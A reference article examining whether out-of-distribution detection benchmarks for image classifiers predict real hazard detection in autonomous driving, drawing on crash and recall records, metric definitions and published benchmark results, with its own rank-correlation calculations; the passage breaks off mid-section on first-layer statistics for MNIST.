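# Validity of out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for hazards in driving and robotics

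## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how benchmarks score them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. The perception model in a car or robot learns from a fixed collection of labelled camera images or lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and it can predict only the classes in that collection. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same kind of data and show the same classes. OOD inputs come from a different distribution, and in most benchmarks they show a class the model never trained on. The model still makes a prediction for them, sometimes with high confidence.

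An OOD detector gives each input a number for how unusual it is, so that the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand over to a human when the number is high. Researchers mostly compare detectors on photographs unrelated to roads. Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, in this case that a detector with a good score would catch the inputs that cause crashes.

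### Unusual inputs in official crash and recall records

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data, the software then switched her label repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", ending with "bicycle" and never using "pedestrian". Each change erased her tracking history, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

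Uber's software labelled unknown objects "other", so in a loose sense it did register something it could not place. But it treated "other" objects as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Once it detected the emergency, it also held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator, who was distracted by her phone, so the crash is not a clean example of a perception failure. It does show a familiar object in an unfamiliar form: a person with a bicycle, at night, away from any crosswalk.

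In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the notice a US manufacturer must file with a recall, describes an error in predicting how the towed vehicle would move. A detector that looks for strange objects might well have classified the pickup as ordinary.

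Chains are a better example of a novel object. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after 16 injury-free collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the object, but does not say how many had each cause. Only Waymo knows whether its training data had a class for a chain strung across the road.

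Conditions can also change while the objects stay the same. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024, and counts nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. FSD has a "degradation detection system", similar to an OOD detector, that should detect when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras and then warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes under review the detector missed the condition or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis was that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has stated concerns but has so far not found a defect.

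A car can detect something unusual and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might be unable to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Everyday objects such as signs and cones can also be arranged in an unusual way, and in some cases only the arrangement shows that a road is closed. In April and May 2026 Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones by driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones of a closed lane near San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which are that the software failed to recognise the zone or that it put avoiding other hazards first. The problem recurred, and closed freeway lanes were among the reasons Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles that November, as Rivers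 (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### From a trained model to an alarm

Most detectors in the research literature sit on top of a model that someone has already trained for another job, usually classifying images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a test suite for such detectors, write the decision as

$$G(x;f)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{OOD}) & \text{if } S(x;f)\ge\lambda\\ 0\ (\text{ID}) & \text{if } S(x;f)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

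Here $f$ is the trained model, $x$ is the input, $S$ is the function that computes the OOD score, and $\lambda$ is the threshold. Researchers try to design a better $S$, but anyone who deploys the detector also has to choose $\lambda$, which sets the operating point, meaning the rates of misses and false alarms. In image classification each image gets one score, while in driving scores may be assigned to individual pixels, lidar points or objects that the perception system has marked with bounding boxes.

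The oldest and simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017. A classifier produces one raw output $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one: $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and the OOD score is $1-\max_k p_k$. Suppose a classifier knows cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A clear photograph of a car might get 0.98 for "car", and so an OOD score of 0.02. A kangaroo might get 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "car", and so an OOD score of 0.45. However, MSP measures the classifier's uncertainty among the known classes, which a novel object may not increase. The probabilities must add up to one over those classes, with no entry for "none of these", so the classifier could still give the kangaroo 0.97 for "pedestrian", and so an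 OOD score of 0.03.

Feature-distance scores start one step earlier in the network. Just before the final classification, the model has turned the image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$, in which images of one class tend to lie close together. The Mahalanobis score takes the distance to the nearest class centre $\mu_c$,

$$S(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

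where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ corrects for directions in which the training features vary a lot anyway. A nearest-neighbour score does without class centres and takes the distance to the closest stored training examples, commonly the $k$-th closest. A kangaroo that the classifier confidently takes for a pedestrian may still lie far from every pedestrian in the training set, and then the distance exposes it. But distance has no regard for the reason. A car in thick fog can lie just as far out.

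### What a benchmark counts as out of distribution

In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, call its unused test images ID, call the images of one or more other datasets OOD, and check whether the detector's scores separate the two groups. In one of the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks, the ID dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The OOD images come from six other public datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of the six because they overlapped with CIFAR, and held back separate OOD classes for tuning the detectors. Earlier papers had often tuned on the test images, which makes detectors look better than they are.

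A dataset can differ from the training data in two ways, called semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it by requiring that the test and training data share no classes. Covariate shift is a change in appearance, $P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, that leaves the correct label for a given image the same, $P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$. For driving, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the kangaroo as an example of an unseen class, and different lighting or weather as an example of changed appearance. It also lists an intermediate case, a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which belongs to a known class but has features that the training set lacks.

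Where that case falls depends on how fine the labels are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is an odd-looking member of a known class if the classifier has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, but something new if it has learned to recognize dogs. Similarly, a street sweeper is a new class for a model with the labels "car" and "bus", but an unusual vehicle for one with only the label "vehicle". Uber's system in Tempe had coarse labels.

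Whether an input counts as OOD also depends on the detector's purpose. In new-class detection, the older and more common aim, only semantic shift counts, so a car in glare is still ID. In failure detection, any input the model gets wrong is OOD, whatever the cause, so the same car is OOD if the model misclassifies it. Most of the events above are closer to failures of this kind, but most benchmarks test new-class detection. OpenOOD v1.5 also has "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which add covariate-shifted images to the ID side, so a detector loses points for flagging a blurry picture of a known class.

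Benchmarks sort their OOD sets into near-OOD, which resembles the training data, and far-OOD, which hardly does. For a model that knows bicycles and motorcycles, a mobility scooter would be near, while a handwritten digit, which a car's camera will never record, would be far. The criterion has changed over time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the suite, called a set near if it had only semantic shift, and far if it also had obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 sorts the sets for CIFAR by image content. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes make similarity hard to judge, it sorts them by how well existing detectors did on each set. This is practical, but it makes "near-OOD is harder" true by construction for ImageNet.

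### AUROC and FPR95

With scores for a set of ID images and a set of OOD images in hand, one can sweep the threshold from high to low and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simpler reading as the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image:

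$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}})>S(x_{\text{ID}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}})=S(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

A detector that guesses gets 50%. No threshold appears in the formula.

FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate at the point where the true positive rate reaches 95%, and so it depends on which kind of image counts as positive. If OOD is positive, one takes the highest threshold $\lambda$ that still flags at least 95% of the OOD images and reports the share of ID images it flags too:

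$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD}+}=P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}})\ge\lambda\big),\quad\text{with } P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}})\ge\lambda\big)\ge 0.95$$

If ID is positive, one takes the lowest threshold $\lambda'$ that lets at least 95% of the ID images pass and reports the share of OOD images that pass with them:

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID}+}=P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}})<\lambda'\big),\quad\text{with } P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}})<\lambda'\big)\ge 0.95$$

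FPR95 can refer to either of two numbers, and lower is better for both. The first is the false alarm rate of a detector set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. The second is the miss rate of a detector set to flag only 5% of ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, that 5% still means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

An example with ten images shows how much they can differ. Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same five ID and five OOD images, and a higher score means the image is more unusual.

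| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five ID images | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.85 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Scores of the five OOD images | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| AUROC | 21/25 = 84% | 21/25 = 84% |
| FPR95, OOD positive | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |
| FPR95, ID positive | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |

There are 25 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. Detector A gives the OOD image the higher score in 21 of them: the four lower OOD scores are each higher than four ID scores, and 0.90 is higher than all five. With only five images of each kind, a rate of at least 95% means all five. A needs a threshold of 0.40 to flag every OOD image, which causes one false alarm, on the ID image that scores 0.85. It needs a threshold just above 0.85 to let every ID image pass, and then it misses four of the five OOD images. Both kinds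 of error are due to that single ID image, perhaps a car against a low sun. Detector B has the opposite problem, one OOD image that looks ordinary. The two detectors have the same AUROC, and which has the better FPR95 depends on whether the convention is to flag at least 95% of OOD images or to pass at least 95% of ID images.

Published benchmarks disagree on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, whereas the first OpenOOD, published a year earlier, treated ID as positive. ImageNet-OOD also counts ID as positive in its definition of AUROC. The choice doesn't change AUROC, because anyone who swaps the labels also reverses the direction of the score, so the same pairs are ranked correctly. But comparing FPR95 values from two papers can mean comparing the rate of false alarms with the rate of misses.

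### From a test score to a hazard

If a paper reports an AUROC of 96% for a new detector, an engineer might conclude that the detector will warn a robotaxi about the next chain, towed pickup or dust cloud. That conclusion covers only the warning, not how the car will respond, since the car in the flood was warned and drove on. Even so, it depends on six linked claims.

1. The score ranks the test images well. AUROC measures exactly this, and it is the claim with the most evidence behind it. By 2022 results on some benchmarks had passed 99%, as Yang and colleagues noted in the first OpenOOD paper.
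2. It does so because of novelty. Two datasets also differ in camera, resolution, framing and source, and a detector that responds to any of these can reach the same AUROC as one that responds to unknown objects. A cue of that kind is a shortcut.
3. The ranking transfers to operational inputs. A benchmark photograph usually has one object in the middle. A chain across a road takes up a few rows of pixels in a frame full of ordinary things, and the perception system may never have reported it as an object at all.
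4. The threshold holds. Somebody has to fix it before the drive, and the rates of misses and false alarms have to stay near their planned values when the city or the weather changes. Uber's one-second delay is an example of what engineers do when they do not trust their alarms.
5. The detected cases are the dangerous ones. AUROC gives a plastic bag on the verge the same weight as a chain at bumper height, and it takes no account of time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long until the driver gets an alert. A detector that is right half a second before impact scores as well on a benchmark as one that is right five seconds before.
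6. The sample is large enough. Waymo's 16 collisions with barriers took about two years to accumulate across a whole fleet. A test set can hold thousands of frames and still contain very few separate encounters, because every frame of one approach to one chain shows the same chain.

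## Whether results on distant dataset pairs carry over to similar ones

A car's camera records roads, so most of the unfamiliar objects it captures are near-OOD. They share the background and lighting of the training images, and often the rough shape of a known class. Zhang and colleagues point out that most test sets in the research literature are far-OOD. This would matter little if both kinds of test ranked detectors in the same order, since developers could then use the easier far-OOD tests to choose the best detector for near-OOD objects.

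### Near and far results in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 allows a comparison of results on distant and similar dataset pairs, because it tests about 40 methods on both under one protocol. Twenty of the methods are post-hoc, the usual kind, which work on an already trained classifier. Another fourteen change the training, four of them using extra images of unknown classes. The remaining six use data augmentation, which alters the training images to give the classifier more variety.

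The largest benchmark in the suite uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the wider ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O. Because the datasets are divided into near and far by measured difficulty, the gap in scores between the groups is partly a result of the division. The division does not determine how detectors rank within each group, so the rankings are a better basis for comparison.

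With a standard ResNet-50 classifier, ASH was the best post-hoc method on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. It prunes the network's late activations before computing a score, and its AUROC was 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD images. ViM, which combines a feature distance with the class outputs, reached 72.08% and 92.68%. MSP, the old baseline, reached 76.02% and 85.23%. ViM therefore scored about seven points higher than MSP on far-OOD images but about four points lower on near-OOD images.

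Zhang and colleagues plotted near-OOD against far-OOD results and interpreted the relationship as roughly proportional, so an improvement in one group is likely to help in the other, although near-OOD results improve more slowly. They suggest this is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data.

### A rank correlation over 19 detectors

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, tests that reading. It is 1 if two lists put the same items in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation below is this reference's own and uses the AUROC values that Zhang and colleagues published for the 19 post-hoc methods with ImageNet-1K results. In it, $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks.

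| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near rank | Far rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TempScale | 77.14 | 87.56 | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| RMDS | 76.99 | 86.38 | 4 | 14 | 100 |
| KLM | 76.64 | 87.60 | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| MLS | 76.46 | 89.57 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 7 | 15 | 64 |
| EBO | 75.89 | 89.47 | 8 | 9.5 | 2.25 |
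| OpenMax | 74.77 | 89.26 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 90.92 | 11 | 5 | 36 |
| DICE | 73.07 | 90.95 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 13 | 6 | 49 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 14 | 3 | 121 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | 15 | 7 | 64 |
| Gram | 61.70 | 79.71 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| MDS | 55.44 | 74.25 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| RankFeat | 50.99 | 53.93 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
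| MDSEns | 49.67 | 67.52 | 19 | 18 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 659.5, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 659.5}{19\times 360}\approx 0.42.$$

That is a moderate agreement, and four methods that do badly on everything supply most of it. Gram, MDS, RankFeat and MDSEns fill the last four places in both lists. Without them the other 15 keep their ranks, the sum falls only to 657.5, and

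$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 657.5}{15\times 224}\approx -0.17.$$

The Pearson correlation of the AUROC values themselves also falls, from 0.90 with all 19 methods to about −0.1 with the 15 that remain when the four weak methods are removed. A plot that includes those four will look like a line because they lie at one end of it.

The second coefficient, −0.17, needs caution because leaving out the weakest methods narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. With 15 methods, a coefficient has to be above about 0.5 or below about −0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so −0.17 indicates no visible relation rather than an inverse one. The coefficient also depends heavily on which methods are included. If ASH and ReAct, which lead both lists, are left out as well, it drops to −0.81 for the remaining 13, which would be an equally poor basis for a theory.

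In practice, far-OOD results separate detectors that work from detectors that don't. But an engineer will be choosing among detectors that work, and far-OOD results are little help in predicting which of those is better on near-OOD images.

Data augmentation gives another way to test whether the two groups improve together. Zhang and colleagues combined six kinds of augmentation with several scores. With MSP, five of the six raised both the near and the far result. With ASH, all six raised the near result, one only slightly, but five lowered the far result. The exception, AugMix, took ASH to 82.16% on near-OOD images, the best near-OOD result in the study, and to 96.05% on far-OOD images.

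The ranking also depends on the underlying classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, ASH reached 75.27% on near-OOD images while MSP reached 88.03%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for ImageNet-1K with a Swin-T transformer in place of the ResNet-50. ASH averaged 45.37% over the same five OOD datasets, which is worse than guessing, while MSP averaged 82.48%. Training also affects the results. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained, and finds that many post-hoc detectors do well with the standard training recipe but get worse with others. A company that trains its own perception model therefore can't assume that the published ranking holds for that model, even on the published test images.

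### Why the right features for one dataset are wrong for another

A feature-distance score compares an image with the training data along all the hundreds or thousands of directions in which the feature vector can vary, but only some of these directions separate known inputs from unknown ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much the other directions worsen detection, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets.

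They first trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to tell ID and OOD images apart from the features of both. A real detector doesn't get OOD examples in advance. They argue that if even the oracle confuses some images, the features lack the information needed to separate them, and no detector based on those features can succeed. Next, to find the most useful directions, they ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. Much of the information was already in the features, but irrelevant directions had obscured it.

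However, the useful directions differ from one OOD dataset to the next. With one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, whose images differ from ImageNet's mainly in their class, made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This may explain why the ranks change in the table above. Each score weights the feature directions differently, and a weighting that works for textures may not work for unfamiliar dog breeds. No one can choose the right weighting without knowing what the next unknown object will look like.

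Sometimes a network's features lack the information needed to detect a new class. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, airplane, cat and truck, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

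Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty work less well on photographs that show several objects, as many in ImageNet do, because the classifier is rightly unsure which object to name. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID set, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6. Street scenes nearly always show several objects too, although scoring each detected object separately avoids some of this problem.

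A network trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still fail on unknown objects that don't resemble the examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where the unknown objects differ each time, so no set of examples could represent them all.

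They conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their experiments support a narrower claim. A three-class network is an extreme case, and richer training helps. With the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell to a little over 5%. The oracle is also linear, while a nearest-neighbour score can follow curved boundaries, so the oracle's error is not strictly irreducible. A method based on the wrong question can also still be of some use, and the 15 working detectors reach 71% to 78% on near-OOD images.

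Defenders of the benchmarks can also point to methods that do well on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to rank all the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, assuming that an unknown object would disturb this order. They compared the method with 34 others in the OpenOOD setup, and on average it came second on near-OOD data and third on far-OOD data. This shows that one method can do well on both, at least on the smaller datasets they used, but not that far-OOD results alone would have identified it as a good method for near-OOD data.

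Some near-OOD failures also come from flaws in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one such failure to a class that the test treated as OOD even though the data used to fit the detector included examples of it. Even without this leak, the more elaborate detector under study brought no benefit.

Li and colleagues' argument still shows only that results on distant dataset pairs are not guaranteed to carry over to similar ones. An average of 78% over hundreds of unknown classes can include a class at 54%, and the average does not show which class that is.

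### Unknown classes from the same source

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested cases like the cat and dog example. They treated a random quarter of the classes in a single dataset as OOD and trained on the rest, a setup they call adjacent OOD detection. The known and unknown images come from the same source and can overlap almost completely. In the facial expression dataset, the same face may appear with a known expression and with an unknown one. They argue that nearly every real system risks this kind of overlap, because a dataset collected today can't contain what appears next year. New vehicle models are one example.

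They used datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes of food. MSP on an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 70.8% on faces, 69.2% on cars and 78.8% on food. Six detectors that learn without labels did much worse, scoring between 46% and 64%, with most results close to guessing. Such detectors had done well on far-OOD tests, including one that they ran themselves, but that success clearly did not carry over. Without labels, nothing in the training marks the expression as more important than the face. This is only a mild warning for driving, where perception models normally learn from labels. The MSP results are more relevant there, and they are in the same range as the near-OOD results on ImageNet.

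The same research group later found that labels can cause the opposite failure. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers trained on one narrow kind of image, such as medical scans, satellite pictures or crops. If every training image is an X-ray, that fact doesn't help to tell one disease from another, so training tends to discard it. As a result, such classifiers can miss even far-OOD images. For one trained on medical images, FPR95 on handwritten digits was 53%. Features from a large pretrained model not trained on the narrow data showed the reverse pattern, with an FPR95 of 0.9% for images from outside the domain but 79.7% for new classes within it.

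Road footage is arguably a narrow domain too, though they did not test it. If it behaves the same way, a good far-OOD result on ImageNet would not guarantee even a good far-OOD result on the road. They propose using both kinds of features, first rejecting images from other domains with a pretrained model, then looking for new classes among the rest with the task's own classifier.

### Evidence from medicine and materials science

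*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) applied the OpenOOD protocol to medicine, testing 24 post-hoc methods on brain scans, microscope images of tumour tissue and video frames from gallbladder operations. ViM, fourteenth on near-OOD images in the table above, came second here with an average near-OOD AUROC of 80.74%. ASH fell to 57.57% and MSP to 53.19%. For the 17 methods that also appear in the OpenOOD table, the rank correlation between near-OOD results in the two benchmarks is about −0.43 (again this reference's own calculation).

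MDSEns, which came last in the ImageNet table, came first here with 96.14%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn against taking this at face value. MDSEns uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the scanner, institution and species differed as well as the cell type, but did far worse when only the cell type differed. Without MDSEns, the correlation is −0.31, which could easily be chance with 16 methods. The ImageNet ranking was not a useful guide with or without MDSEns.

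In the surgical benchmark, 19 of the 24 methods did worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, contrary to the expectation that far-OOD images are easier to detect. MSP fell from 50.16% to 32.51%. One cause is overconfidence. The classifier gave real graspers, a type of surgical instrument, an average probability of 79%, but gave 94% to unfamiliar robotic instruments that it mistook for graspers. Another cause is how the task is defined. One far-OOD dataset shows polyps in the bowel, and the classifier confidently labeled many of these images "No-Instrument", which is arguably correct.

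Feature-based methods did better on the medical images, and methods based on class probabilities did better on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this may be because medical images vary less and medical classifiers have few classes. Driving systems also have few classes, so they may resemble the medical case more than ImageNet in this respect, but this is an untested guess. In materials science, where the inputs are not photographs, *MOOD* (2026) reports a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance for every unsupervised detector across 264 settings.

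### Large pretrained models and what is new to them

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, needs no training on the ID dataset. The user supplies a list of class names, and the model measures how well an image matches each. In the first tests by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but the results on near-OOD images were unclear. DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, was better on both after they added a simple classifier on top.

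"Out of distribution" means something different for a model like CLIP. An image counts as OOD if its class is not on the user's list, even if the model has seen thousands of captioned pictures of that class. The test then measures whether the model can tell that a familiar thing is not on the list. This affected the adjacent tests by Yang and colleagues, which included CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP, with three ways of computing the score. The best reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, well above the ordinary classifier, but only 58.7% on facial expressions. The pretraining data contained many pictures captioned with the make and model of a car, but the pictures captioned with the word "angry" included some without a face, such as an angry fist.

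This kind of help is useful to a road vehicle whatever it is called, because a sofa on a motorway is dangerous even if the model can already recognise sofas. But the benchmark score then partly measures how well the captions covered the test classes, and it will carry over only to hazards that the captions covered equally well. *COOkeD* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that researchers usually test these detectors within "CLIP's comfort zone".

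Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection…*, tested nine CLIP-based detectors on distant dataset pairs and then on more similar ones. All nine scored between 90% and 95% on the common far-OOD datasets, but between 60% and 83% on SSB-hard and NINCO. They scored between 67% and 81% on ImageNet-X, a new test that the researchers built by splitting closely related ImageNet classes between ID and OOD, so that a dalmatian is ID and a Great Pyrenees is OOD.

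By this reference's calculation, the rank correlation between the common datasets and the SSB-hard and NINCO pair is 0.85, so the far-OOD ranking did carry over for these detectors, which supports the benchmarks' defenders. The correlation between the common datasets and ImageNet-X is only 0.22, and NegLabel, the best detector on the common datasets, came eighth of nine on ImageNet-X. With nine detectors, neither correlation is precise. One difference is that SSB-hard and NINCO come from different collections than the ID images, whereas ImageNet-X takes its ID and OOD images from the same collection.

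The furthest stage used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with half of the animal species held out and some cameras in new places. Results there had a correlation of 0.12 with results on the common datasets, and NegPrompt, which came first on ImageNet-X, came last with 57.62%. Without extra training, CLIP named the right species for fewer than 8% of the known animals at familiar camera sites. On satellite images, no detector scored above 57%.

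Newer and larger models have not closed the gap. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 wrongly labelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They set each detector to pass 95% of the correctly labelled images and counted how many of the 655 also passed. Among models trained on ImageNet's labels, the lowest pass rate was 64.4%, from the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. For CLIP-type models that compared images only with the thousand class names, the rate was at least 87%. No combination of model and detector had a rate below 51%. These photographs are harder than random unknown objects because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for a known class. They are a fair sample of one kind of hazard, objects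 that even a person mistakes for something familiar at first glance.

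## Low-level image statistics as shortcuts in benchmark pairs

Unlike Fi-ImageNet, most benchmarks take their ID and OOD images from different collections, so a detector can separate them by how the images were taken, cropped or saved. Rozumnyi and colleagues criticize even NINCO and ImageNet-OOD for this, two of the more careful test sets, because both include images from outside ImageNet-1K.

Suppose a researcher uses CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel photographs as the ID images and large photographs of rooms as the OOD set. The researcher must first shrink the room photographs. A good resizing routine averages neighbouring pixels, but a crude one keeps only every eighth pixel, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. Another collection may consist of heavily compressed JPEG files, with faint square blocks in every picture, or of products photographed against a white background. A detector can use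 speckle, blocks or white backgrounds as shortcuts to tell the two sets apart. These shortcuts don't help on a road, where one camera records both the chain and the asphalt around it.

### A smoothness score without a neural network

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, a paper that mainly proposes a new detector, showed how little it takes to separate some popular pairs. Many researchers had tested CIFAR-10 detectors on resized versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Tack and colleagues noticed artificial noise in these images, which they traced to faulty resizing, and they wrote a score that measures nothing but smoothness. It starts from the total variation of an image,

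$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}\big(x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal N$ contains all pairs of neighbouring pixels. The score is the distance from the average total variation of the $M$ training images:

$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\Big|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|.$$

Three invented rows of four pixels show how it behaves, if the training average is 1,400.

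| Row | Pixel values | TV | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100, 130, 125, 105 | 900 + 25 + 400 = 1,325 | 75 |
| Very smooth | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 1,388 |
| Speckled | 100, 140, 100, 140 | 1,600 + 1,600 + 1,600 = 4,800 | 3,400 |

Because of the absolute value, an image can get a high score for being too rough or too smooth. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Tack and colleagues obtained these results:

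| OOD set | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, old resizing | 95.70% |
| ImageNet, old resizing | 90.53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.88% |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 66.17% |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% |
| LSUN, repaired | 44.13% |

The repaired sets contain new images from LSUN and ImageNet, shrunk with a standard routine. The LSUN images show the same ten kinds of scene as before, so the drop from 95.70% to 44.13% is almost entirely due to the resizing. The ImageNet comparison isolates the effect of resizing less well, because the repaired set also covers different classes.

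This doesn't prove that published detectors relied on the speckle, because they could have recognised that the images showed rooms. A score of 95% on the old LSUN set is consistent with either explanation. The house-number images have a similar problem, even though they weren't badly resized.

### First-layer statistics on the MNIST benchmark

Another test of this kind used the first layer of a trained network, which responds mostly to edges and brightness. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each channel $c$ of the first layer, with activations $z_{c,h,w}$ at $H\times W$ positions, they computed the mean and the standard deviation:

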